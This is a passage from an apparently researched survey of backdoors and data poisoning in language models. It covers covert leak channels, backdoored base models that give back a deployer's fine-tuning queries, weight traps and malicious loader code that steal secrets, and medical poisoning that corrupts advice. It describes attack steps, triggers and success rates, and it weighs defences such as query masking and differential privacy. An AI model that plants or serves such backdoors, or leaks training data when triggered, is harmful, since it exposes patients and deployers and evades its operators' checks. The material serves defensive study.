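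Further training on clean data quickly damaged the channel. After about 1,500 examples, the share of correct bits had fallen from 96% to 65%, and no complete secret survived. Meier and colleagues took these examples from the same instruction collection they had used to train the attack, so training on a deployer's own letters might damage the channel more slowly or more quickly. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model before using it is still likely to weaken the channel without knowing it exists.

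Rewriting the text should also be effective. Each replaced token has an even chance of falling in the wrong group, and an added or deleted token shifts every bit after it. If an editor replaced one token in five and changed nothing else, each bit would be right at most 90% of the time, and a 32-bit secret would survive intact with probability 0.9³² ≈ 3%. Meier and colleagues did not measure this, but they accept that paraphrasing is an effective defence against their method. They did test decoding from later in the text, where the model had begun to repeat the secret, and the result shows that one untouched passage can be enough to recover it.

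A press release that several people revise is therefore a poor way to leak a secret. Automatic email replies work much better for the attacker, because nobody edits them and the attacker can send several emails to collect more copies of the same secret.

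## How a backdoored base model can expose the data used to adapt it

The attacks described so far steal text that the assistant can read while working. A backdoor can also expose a deployer's fine-tuning records by exploiting the traces of those records left in the model's weights.

Suppose a clinic downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its own computers using 5,000 past exchanges between patients and staff, and offers the result as a chat service. The model provider never sees the training files, but it can open an account on the service like anyone else. If the provider planted a suitable backdoor before publishing the model, it can use that account to recover many of the patients' messages word for word.

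### How the provider gets the messages back

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Tsinghua University, describes building and testing such a backdoor. It targets the users' queries in the fine-tuning data rather than the answers. An outsider cannot easily reconstruct the queries, but anyone who has them can get good answers from another model. In the clinic's data, the queries also contain the patients' own accounts of their symptoms.

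The attack has three stages.

1. Before publishing the model, the provider trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data. The instruction names the word that the query should start with. The provider mixes this training with ordinary examples so that the model remains a good assistant.
2. The clinic fine-tunes the model. Its data doesn't contain the secret instruction, so the model keeps the habit of answering it with a training query. But the clinic's queries now replace the provider's as the text the model reproduces.
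3. The provider sends the instruction to the finished service many times, with common first words such as "What" and "How", and collects the answers.

The provider needs the text of the answers but not the adapted model's weights. It also has to know which services use its model, but deployers often name their base model. If they don't, a second backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a fixed question can identify the model.

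The second stage works because the model learns what the clinic's queries look like with or without the backdoor, and the backdoor gives the provider access to that knowledge. To check this, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the word after "Please" when it was told to repeat a training query with its probabilities when it was continuing a user's message. These second probabilities reflect the queries it has learned. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

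### What the backdoor adds to ordinary memorisation

To separate the backdoor's effect from ordinary memorisation, Zhang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without the backdoor and gave both the same instruction. They used four open-weight models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters and two public datasets of 5,000 examples each. Dolly contains general requests, and Finance adds questions about money. At most 0.28% of the queries in either dataset also appeared in the provider's training data.

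Their main score compares an answer with the closest training query. If the query has *q* tokens, the answer has *r* tokens and the first *p* tokens of both agree, the score is

2*p*/(*q* + *r*).

Two 20-token texts whose first 12 tokens match score 24/40, or 60%. The table shows the best score among ten answers, averaged over many first words.

| Model | Dolly, no backdoor | Dolly, backdoor | Finance, no backdoor | Finance, backdoor |
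|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 23.5% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.8% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% | 81.3% | 38.2% | 76.5% |

The backdoor made the score two to nearly three times as high. The smallest model leaked least, so a deployer who chooses a larger model for its quality may also expose more data. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% on a standard test of general knowledge, the same as the clean version.

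The difference is larger for exact copies of whole queries. From 15,000 answers, the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B revealed 1,980 of the 5,000 Dolly queries (39.6%). The paper gives two figures for the model without a backdoor, 5.0% and 9.1%, or 250 and 455 queries, so the backdoor exposed four to eight times as many.

The highest rate in what the researchers call practical settings was 76.3%, or 3,815 queries. In these settings, the provider doesn't know how the queries begin, so it tries common first words from public datasets and collects 2,000 answers for each word that seems to work. This can add up to 100,000 answers for 50 words. The 94.9% result, for Qwen2.5-32B, assumes that the provider knows every first word and how many queries start with it. It also took a million answers, or 200 per training query. If a service limited each account to 100 messages a day, a provider with 100 accounts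 would need ten days to collect 100,000 answers and 100 days to collect a million.

The comparison shows only how much the backdoor improves one particular request, and a better attack on the clean model might narrow the gap. The "practical" setting was also slightly easier for Dolly than it sounds, because the public list of first words came partly from Dolly itself. The 30 most common first words from the other two sources would still have covered 63.6% of the Dolly queries and 44.3% of the Finance queries.

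The provider also can't easily tell a real query from an invented one. On average, only about 20% to 50% of an answer matched a training query, so the 3,815 exact copies would be mixed with many partial or invented queries. Real queries tend to come up repeatedly, which helps to identify them. An invented query that names a real person and a plausible illness could still harm that person if the provider believed or published it.

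### Why training on the queries matters

A model learns by reducing its loss, which is high when it gives the correct next token a low probability. For one training example, the loss can have two parts:

*L* = −Σ log *P*(query token | earlier tokens) − Σ log *P*(answer token | query and earlier answer tokens).

The first sum rewards the model for predicting what the patient wrote. For example, it trains the model to follow "My father has had" with "chest pain since Tuesday". The clinic doesn't need this, because its assistant only has to write the answers. But TRL 0.15.1, the version of Hugging Face's popular training tool that the researchers used, includes both sums by default.

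The deployer can use masking, which means leaving out the first sum. The model then still receives the queries as input but is no longer trained to produce them. With masking, the best-of-ten score for the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly fell from 63.5% to 14.3%, below the 27.4% for the clean model trained without masking.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested is satisfactory, but they treat training on queries as a condition of the attack and don't count masking the queries as a defence. The masking result looks like the most useful one in the paper for a deployer. Masking takes one change to the training settings, although the experiment measured only extraction, not the quality of the model's answers. Masking also doesn't stop the model from memorising the staff's replies, which may repeat a patient's name and diagnosis. A different backdoor might target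 those replies, though this one doesn't.

The next table shows how masking and the other measures affected the best-of-ten score. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly, except those for differential privacy, which the researchers tested on Llama3.1-8B with 5,000 mathematics problems.

| Measure | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the queries | 63.5% | 14.3% | Not measured |
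| Fine-tuning only a LoRA adapter | 63.5% | 63.1% | Not measured |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 63.5% | 66.0% | Not measured |
| Adding 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests | 63.5% | 72.4% | Extra training data |
| Differential privacy | 83.0% | 3.0% to 4.2% | Accuracy fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%; about 1.5 times the training time and memory |

Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse because the model saw each query more often. The score rose with each pass through the data and levelled off after seven or eight passes. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken some of the backdoors described in earlier sections, but in this attack the clean data is what the attacker wants, and more training makes the model memorize it more strongly.

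A suspicious deployer could also ask the model, in plain language, to repeat its training queries. When the secret instruction was in plain language, a differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the queries from the backdoored model and 4.6% from a clean one. That difference would be a clear warning. When the secret instruction was meaningless text, the plain request recovered only 6.2%. The test takes almost no effort, but a low result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

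### What differential privacy can promise

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. Suppose *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and *M* is a training procedure with some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*,

where *δ* is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller *ε*, called the privacy budget, gives a stronger promise. With *ε* = 0.05, adding one patient's letter can make any outcome at most about 1.05 times as likely, apart from *δ*. With *ε* = 4 the factor is about 55, and with *ε* = 100 it is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which promises nothing of practical value.

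The usual method, DP-SGD, calculates how each training example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise usually hides details found in only one letter, so the model learns less, but it can still learn patterns that many letters share.

In the tests by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, even *ε* = 100 cut the best-of-ten score to 4.2%. Accuracy on new mathematics problems was 14.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 4.6% at *ε* = 100 and 1.2% at *ε* = 4. These losses are severe, but they come from one model and one difficult subject, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a clinic would lose on appointment queries.

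The experiment tested only one attack, whereas the formal guarantee covers every possible attack. The result alone is therefore not enough reason for a clinic to choose a large *ε*, even though that setting stopped the extraction and reduced accuracy less. Work from 2024 shows why the broader guarantee matters when the provider is dishonest.

### Earlier attacks and the access they needed

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, edited a model's weights so that fine-tuning would store individual training examples in them. They call the edited parts data traps. A trap is a neuron with weights **w** and bias *b* that stays off for almost every input. When an input **x** does turn it on, training changes the weights by −*c***x** and the bias by −*c*, where *c* depends on the learning rate and the error. The attacker knows the original values, so dividing one change by the other gives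 the input:

(−*c***x**)/(−*c*) = **x**.

For example, if **x** is (0.2, 0.9) and *c* is 10, the weights change by (−2, −9) and the bias by −10, and dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (0.2, 0.9). The neuron must then stay off, or later examples would overwrite the first. The same update lowers the neuron's signal for a later input **z** by *c*(**x** · **z** + 1). If all input values are between 0 and 1, the signal drops by at least *c*, so a large *c* keeps the neuron off for the rest of the training.

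With this method, Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from fine-tuned transformers, including nearly perfect copies of questions used to fine-tune the language model BERT. They had to read the fine-tuned weights, so a clinic that offers only a chat service would not be exposed to this version of the attack unless someone stole the weights. A clinic that published its weights would be exposed.

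With queries alone, Feng and Tramèr could recover whole inputs only from small networks. They could also tell whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data (membership inference). For a clinic, that could reveal that a particular person was a patient. Their backdoor for this attack has a neuron that responds only to the target record. Under DP-SGD, almost all of the change the record is allowed to make then goes into that neuron's weights, which is the worst case the privacy calculation assumes. On small image models, the leak came close to the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr conclude that privacy budgets above about 8 are unsafe if the deployer doesn't trust the provider.

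Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), applied membership inference to both language models and image models. It recommends that the original providers publish checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the model file. Like digital signatures, checksums can't reveal a backdoor that the original provider planted.

*PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) increases ordinary memorisation without planting a trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense. The attacker first trains the model on text similar to the victim's. The model then has few general patterns left to learn during fine-tuning and soon starts to memorise individual records. If the victim stops training at a chosen level of quality, the attacker can instead publish a deliberately weakened model, which needs more passes over the private data to reach that level.

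They tested this on versions of GPT-2 with up to 774 million parameters. In one test with medical abstracts, at a threshold that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 records from outside the training set, the attack identified 68.33% of the training records, compared with 0.52% for a normal model. Both models had been fine-tuned through a small adapter. When the victim trained all the weights, the normal model already exposed 73.04%, which left much less room for the attack to increase exposure.

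The same paper reports that the altered model exposed three email addresses despite a privacy budget of *ε* = 0.05, while a normal model exposed none. The attacker already had the victim's emails with the addresses and phone numbers blanked out, so the result is better evidence against publishing "anonymised" training data than evidence that strict budgets generally fail. The privacy guarantee also covers one record at a time, so an address that recurs in many emails has weaker protection than one that appears in a single email.

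| Attack | Access after fine-tuning | What the attacker must already have | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr, data traps | The finished weights | The original weights | Dozens of training examples |
| Feng and Tramèr, membership | Queries that return numerical scores | The record in question | Whether training included it |
| Liu and colleagues | Queries that return the loss on a chosen text | Text similar to the victim's | Membership, and some text |
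| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | Ordinary answers | Likely first words | Up to 76.3% of queries |

Ordinary chat services don't report the model's loss on a text, so the only attack in the table that applies to the clinic's service as it stands is the Tsinghua one.

Two papers consider attackers who poison the training data instead of publishing the base model, so a trustworthy base model doesn't rule out their attacks. One attacker in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) does this and later extracts other people's records through queries. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attacker submits poisoned examples to a dataset that many people contribute to, then asks the finished model about chosen topics to draw out the other contributors' questions.

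### Malicious code that comes with the weights

Some models come with code that defines their architecture, so loading them means running their provider's code. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face require this.

One demonstrated attack hides in code that runs while the deployer fine-tunes the model. The code searches the training data for strings that look like access keys, identity numbers, card numbers or contact details. It then makes the model memorise each one in a form that the attacker can request later, with a check value that shows whether the answer is genuine. The weights can be clean when the deployer downloads them, so inspecting them then would not reveal the attack.

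The attack needs no network connection during training. On a connected computer, malicious code could upload the training data directly, so the attack matters most to organisations that train offline to protect that data.

In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Li and colleagues planted synthetic secrets in emails, medical questions and program code. The attack recovered at least 98% of them exactly in each case, and the model's performance on its main task fell by less than 3%. The Tsinghua attack, which works through the weights alone, recovered none. It relies on the model learning how ordinary sentences continue, but a random key that appears once can't be predicted from the words before it. A backdoor in the weights alone may therefore put a patient's description of an illness at greater risk than the identity number beside it.

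The success rate fell when the model had to store more secrets. In the medical data, it dropped to 17.08% when secrets made up 0.82% of all tokens, or to 46.77% for a larger model with 8 billion parameters. In the main tests, secrets made up 0.37% of tokens, roughly the natural share of private details in the email dataset. Real datasets contain such details, sometimes even after cleaning. Li and colleagues cite an inspection by South Korea's privacy regulator that found national identity and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

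Four standard code scanners raised no alerts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify the theft in any of 30 reviews, although the researchers had asked for a general safety review and had not mentioned backdoors. One review rated the code's unusual handling of training as a high risk to the model's reliability. A careful person who followed the data through the code might well have found the attack.

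Differential privacy with *ε* = 4 reduced the attack's success to zero, but on tasks where the model depended on fine-tuning, it also removed more than half of the resulting improvement. The malicious code could switch this protection off, because it runs inside the same training program. Li and colleagues consider it more direct to remove credentials from the data before training and to refuse to run code that comes with a model, although refusing rules out some models altogether. Query limits would help less here than against the Tsinghua attack, because by their calculation an attacker could collect about 850 secrets with fewer than 900 queries.

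## Applications in which a hidden trigger does most harm

The same backdoor can put people at very different risk in different assistants, depending on what personal information the assistant has access to and what people do with its answers. Health care is high-risk in both respects, and most of the relevant experiments come from medicine. For several other applications, the argument that a backdoor would be harmful relies partly or wholly on analogy.

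### Leaked data and corrupted advice

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) lists leaking sensitive data and manipulating outputs among the purposes of a backdoor. Suppose the word "warfarin", the name of a blood thinner, triggers a backdoor in a clinic's assistant. When a patient asks about the drug, the assistant might send her medical record to the attacker. It might also tell her that she can safely take ibuprofen with warfarin, although the combination raises her risk of serious bleeding. If the assistant can change prescriptions itself, the backdoor could make it change hers in a harmful way.

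Corrupting advice is easier for the attacker than leaking patient records, because the advice reaches the patient in the ordinary answer, while the records need a route out of the deployment. But somebody may catch bad advice in time. If the assistant recommends 100 dangerous drug combinations and a pharmacist catches 95, five reach patients. The pharmacist's check would not prevent a leak of records.

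Five criteria help to compare applications:

- **Sensitivity.** A diagnosis of HIV can do more damage in the wrong hands than a shopping list.
- **Ease of identification.** A leak hurts a particular person only if someone can work out whom it describes. Removing the name may not help if the record mentions a rare disease and a small town.
- **Reversibility.** A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again.
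- **Reliance.** Corrupted advice does more harm when people act on it without checking. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* warns that patients who trust a model too much may delay getting professional care.
- **Natural triggers.** The attacker wants words that the intended victims use often and other people seldom use. Specialised fields have many such words.

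### False medical information in training data

The best-known medical poisoning experiment used no secret trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that Alber and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. The dataset was the Pile, a large public collection of text. According to TechSpot, they used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation on 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. When they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields, the resulting models gave more harmful answers in that field and on unrelated medical subjects.

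Alber and colleagues then reduced the dose to 0.001% of the training tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their result that 2,000 false articles about vaccines, making up one million of 100 billion tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot instead reports the share of the model's answers that contained incorrect information, which was more than 7% at the same dose. The 7% is hard to interpret without the error rate of an unpoisoned model, which also gets some medical questions wrong.

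They also estimated that poisoning the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, which learned from two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This is an extrapolation. The experiment used 1,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 500 tokens per article, and the estimate uses the same length:

0.001% × 2 trillion ÷ 40,000 = 500.

It therefore assumes that the attacker must keep the poisoned share constant as the dataset grows. This assumption is more reasonable for misinformation than for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because a larger dataset contains more accurate articles about vaccines, which compete with the false ones. Souly and colleagues' results might suggest that 2,000 articles would still be enough in a larger dataset, but their triggers were rare in clean text.

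The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. But ordinary users could come across the false information by asking about the right subject. A secret trigger would make it much harder to find.

### Poisoned fine-tuning and plausible advice

A medical assistant that discourages vaccination has to give a believable reason, which is harder to teach than a fixed phrase. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested whether fine-tuning could teach a model to give such reasons. They had GPT-4 summarise 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records with names removed, and used 1,000 of the summaries for fine-tuning and 200 for testing.

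The attacker wanted the models to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen with warfarin, and order unnecessary scans. The table shows how often each model made these recommendations after fine-tuning on clean or poisoned answers.

| Model | Vaccine: clean | Vaccine: poisoned | Dangerous drugs: clean | Dangerous drugs: poisoned | MRI scan: clean | MRI scan: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
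| GPT-4 | 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 21.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 20.4% | 0.5% | 60.2% | 45.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Some poisoned answers recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, or MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The models supported these recommendations with reasons drawn from the patient's condition. A doctor should notice either mistake, but a patient might not.

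Low vaccination rates alone would not have revealed the tampering. Before any fine-tuning, the models Yang and colleagues tested recommended the vaccine to between 8% and 100% of the same kind of patients. A hospital that saw a model advise against vaccination could easily assume the model was overcautious.

In Yang and colleagues' attack, ordinary questions about vaccines, drugs or tests produced the bad advice without a secret trigger, so these models would misbehave with nearly every patient. The attack also needed much more poisoned data than the few hundred documents used in some of the experiments described earlier. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect kept growing until about 75% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious, so the attack mainly suits someone who publishes a finished model.

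The poisoned and clean versions of GPT-4o are reported to perform at the same level on medical benchmarks, which is broadly true but not in every case. The version trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, while its clean counterpart scored 73.6%. The standard errors were about 0.7 points each, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the difference. A hospital would still struggle to use the lower score as a warning, because it would not have the clean version for comparison.

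In an earlier Mayo Clinic study, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Das, Tariq and colleagues manipulated BioGPT, a small biomedical model, in a similar way. In one example, the model recommended mesna instead of Tylenol for pain in breast-cancer patients. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and is not a painkiller. Das and colleagues call "mesna" the trigger word, but in the sense used here, the trigger was the question about pain, and "mesna" was the word they wanted in the answer.

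### Secret words and ordinary symptoms

*BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) planted secret triggers in four small clinical models while fine-tuning them to predict, from notes on the first 48 hours of intensive care, whether a patient would die in hospital. The training made some of each model's attention heads focus on meaningless strings such as "mn" and "cf". The models gave the attacker's chosen prediction for 88% to 91% of notes that contained the trigger. On other notes, they separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as models trained without the trigger.

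One backdoor made the model predict survival for patients who had died, with a success rate of 90.3%. Part of that rate may be ordinary error. The patient survived in 2,748 of the 3,107 hospital stays in the test set, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 88.4% of the time. The backdoored model was right about 89.5% of notes without the trigger, and it could have reached that accuracy while missing most deaths.

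Lyu and colleagues also planted the opposite backdoor, which made the model predict death for patients who had survived. It had the same success rate, 90.3%, but is much stronger evidence that the trigger changes predictions. This model classified 89.1% of clean notes correctly and got roughly 339 stays wrong. Even if all 339 errors were false predictions of death, they would amount to only 12% of the survivors, so the trigger must account for the rest of the 90.3%.

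A string such as "mn" suits an insider who can edit the notes and wants to harm a particular patient. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) tested words that real patients use. Poisoned training data made three small models diagnose high blood pressure when the text mentioned fever, although they had 22 conditions to choose from. The attack worked in 69% to 96% of triggered cases. But fever is so common that the backdoor would be easy to notice, since a doctor would soon wonder why so many feverish patients were diagnosed with high blood pressure.

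The second medical attack is harder to spot. When a patient mentioned vision problems, a chatbot recommended a particular clinic and added a booking link. The attack's strength is uncertain because the paper reports success rates of 31% to 100% across seven chatbots in one set of results, but also states that the attack peaked at 46%. None of the chatbots had more than about one billion parameters. If such a link led to a fake booking page that asked for the patient's insurance number, the corrupted advice would also cause a data leak.

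The trigger can even be the question that the attacker wants to answer. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) used "Can you suggest a clinic?" as the trigger to make a medical model advertise a clinic. Their attack targets federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own computers and send only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which is never supposed to see their data. The attacker is the server's operator, who reconstructs some of the training text from the weight changes and uses it to plant a backdoor just before releasing the model.

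In a preliminary test with Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared three sources for a poisoned set of 200 examples, of which 20 contained the trigger.

| Source of the examples | Attack success rate | Quality of ordinary answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – | 7.69 |
| Written by another language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The participants' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

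The operator has to reconstruct the participants' own data because only that data gave a reliable backdoor without an obvious loss of quality. Even then, answers containing the advertisement scored only 6.13. In the main experiments, which also covered mental-health and legal questions, the attack succeeded nearly every time once the server had reconstructed only 5% to 20% of the data it received. Reconstructing the data also breaches confidentiality, but this happens during training and doesn't depend on the backdoor.

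In counselling, an attacker may want to influence a whole conversation instead of one answer. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a backdoor that steers a client over three turns. With the larger amounts of poisoned data, the first step succeeded in 91.8% to 97.8% of tests. The experiment assumed that the client's replies would roughly follow the attacker's plan, and the paper does not claim equally strong results in real counselling.

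### What the medical experiments show about privacy

The next table separates tests of a trigger from tests of a leak.

| Study | Harm | What set it off | Did it test a planted leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | False medical information | Any question on the subject | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Bad advice on vaccines, drugs and tests | The ordinary clinical question | No |
| Das and colleagues | Wrong treatment for breast-cancer patients | The ordinary clinical question | No |
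| Lyu and colleagues | Wrong predictions of death or survival | A secret string | No |
| Afane and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis or biased referral | Everyday medical words | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Advertising | An everyday question | No, but the server reconstructed training text |

These studies therefore support the claim that a hidden trigger can corrupt medical advice, but they do not show whether it can make a medical assistant disclose a patient's record. Das and colleagues state that they did not explore privacy. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) tested privacy in a model trained on health records, but that model had no backdoor. It found a limited but real ability to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data.

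The best evidence for planted leaks comes from the attacks on general models described earlier, such as Back-Reveal's version for caregivers. Similar attacks would probably work on a clinic's assistant with the same memory and tools, but this is an inference from separate experiments, and the clinic might restrict its assistant in ways the experiments did not.

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that hidden triggers could make a model disclose patient information or take unauthorised actions, but their article is a viewpoint with no experiments. They add that privacy rules contribute to the problem, because hospitals often have to run open models on their own servers to keep records in-house, and may then depend on a publisher they don't know.

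Hospitals already use language models to write clinical notes, suggest diagnoses and answer patients, according to Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes unofficial use, in which clinicians paste patients' information into consumer chatbots. A backdoor in one of those chatbots could expose a hospital's patients even if the hospital had never approved the chatbot. According to the same article, prompt injection is often more pressing than poisoning for assistants that retrieve documents or use tools.

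Abtahi and colleagues set out eight ways in which an attacker might poison medical systems. In one, people pose as patients and recite scripted histories to an AI scribe, a tool that turns consultations into notes, so that false records enter the hospital's database and later its training data. In another, a compromised commercial model reaches 50 to 200 institutions at once. Abtahi and colleagues based these scenarios on analysis rather than experiments. They describe them as projections, not documented incidents, and have low confidence in the scribe scenario. All eight scenarios involve corrupted decisions or records rather than stolen data.

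Their claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical system, whatever the size of its dataset, also warrants caution because it combines results from image classifiers, language models and other systems. Yang and colleagues, who tested realistic medical advice directly, concluded that complex tasks need a higher concentration of poisoned samples. The low figure is more convincing for simple behaviours, such as choosing a fixed label, than for complex ones, such as writing a believable argument against a vaccine.

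### Comparing health care with other applications

The triggers and harms in this table are illustrations of what an attacker might choose.

| Application | Data the assistant may hold | Plausible natural trigger | Harm from a leak | Harm from corrupted advice or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Diagnoses, prescriptions, family history | The name of a drug | Blackmail or discrimination | A dangerous prescription |
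| Personal assistant with long memory | Years of conversations, contacts, location | "My divorce" | Stalking or fraud based on a detailed profile | Steering a user's decisions over months |
| Software development | Source code, passwords, access keys | A request to deploy the program | A break-in at the company | A security flaw that reaches every customer |
| Legal and office work | Contracts, salaries, confidential letters | "Settlement offer" | An opponent learns the client's lowest offer | A missed deadline or an altered clause |
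| Finance | Balances, transactions, identity numbers | "Mortgage application" | Identity theft | A payment to the attacker |
| Government services | Tax, benefit and immigration records | "Asylum claim" | Persecution of a claimant's family | An eligible person doesn't apply for help |

Leaks from a personal assistant with a long memory may be as dangerous as leaks from a medical one. Users tell it about their health without seeing a doctor, and their account usually identifies them. It may also store details that patients don't usually give a clinic, such as their debts, the state of their marriage and where they will be on Friday. Such products are already in use, and prompt-injection attacks have been demonstrated on ChatGPT and Gemini. Back-Reveal comes close to directly testing a backdoor in such an assistant, but the evidence does not yet include a compromised model in a real product.

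The evidence is more direct for software development. Chaos Labs, AISLE and ProjectDiscovery all planted backdoors in models that could write code or use developers' tools, and programmers already give coding agents access to their files. Most source code isn't personal data, but it often comes with keys to databases that contain a lot of personal data. Cancelling a stolen key doesn't protect people whose data the attacker has already copied.

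Relying on an assistant is also a particular problem in software, where a single flaw of the kind the "Sleeper Agents" models wrote can affect everyone who installs the program. Programmers usually test and review code before releasing it, so they are more likely than a patient to catch corrupted output. A busy programmer who accepts thousands of lines from an assistant loses much of that advantage.

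In office work, EchoLeak and SearchLeak showed how much company data Microsoft 365 Copilot can reach. Neither involved a backdoor, but by analogy, a backdoored assistant with the same access could reach the same files. In legal work, Zhu and colleagues tested a natural trigger, but the behaviour they planted was advertising. A law firm would worry more about the disclosure of a client's secrets, which cannot be undone once the other side has read them.

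The evidence for harm in finance comes from one relevant experiment, the voice-trigger study's transfers from a simulated bank. A real bank may ask the customer for confirmation, delay a suspicious payment or recover the money afterwards. These safeguards make many corrupted payments easier to reverse than a bad medical decision, but they don't help a customer whose identity number and income have leaked.

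The case for including government services rests entirely on analogy with assistants that hold similar records. The harm could be worse in government services because people usually can't switch to another tax office or immigration service as they can switch banks, and because someone who gets a wrong answer about a benefit may not know they were entitled to it, and so never complain.

### Legal duties and responsibility for a breach

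Data-protection law makes a leak more serious for the deployer when the data is sensitive. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most health-care providers and insurers, and the contractors that handle patient information for them, called "business associates". A clinic that uses a hosted assistant to handle patient information needs a business associate agreement with the company that runs the assistant. After a breach of unprotected patient information, the clinic must notify the patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the clinic must also tell the federal health department within the same period.

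Whether HIPAA protects health information depends on who holds it. If a patient describes her symptoms to a consumer chatbot, the company behind it is usually not acting for her doctor, so HIPAA does not apply, though other laws may.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), extra protection depends mainly on the kind of data. Article 9 protects "special categories", which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade-union membership and sexual orientation. An organisation may use such data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of medical care. This restriction can affect any assistant with a free-text box, because users may mention their illness or religion while asking about something else.

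Under the GDPR, the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also inform the people affected. Fines for violating basic rules such as Article 9 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for inadequate security is half that.

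These laws mostly cover data, so bad medical advice more often falls under negligence or product liability. But the GDPR defines a breach to include unauthorised alteration as well as disclosure. A backdoor that changed a patient's stored prescription could therefore count as a data breach even if no data left the hospital.

The attacker is to blame for a planted leak, but may be anonymous or in another country, which leaves most of the legal duties with the deployer. If a clinic downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the clinic remains responsible for protecting patient data. The model's publisher never handles that data on the clinic's behalf, so it is normally neither a business associate under HIPAA nor a "processor", the GDPR's term for a contractor that handles personal data for another organization. If the clinic uses a hosted service instead, the company that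 runs the service usually has legal duties too, and the contract may settle how the two share the costs.

A breach does not by itself mean that the clinic broke the law, because the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, not perfect security. A controller can avoid paying compensation if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage. A clinic that ran an unknown publisher's model with access to every record and the open internet would struggle to prove this. The outcome is much less clear for a clinic that chose a reputable model, restricted its access and still missed the backdoor.

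Privacy law can also make a backdoor harder to discover. Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA and the GDPR may restrict the comparisons between patients and institutions that would reveal a pattern of poisoned decisions. For example, if ten hospitals each saw one odd recommendation, it might take a combined record to show that all ten patients had mentioned the same drug. The researchers estimate that poisoning commonly goes unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and for years in some shared systems, but they base these figures on their scenarios rather than on measurements of real attacks.

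## How well backdoors can be detected and removed

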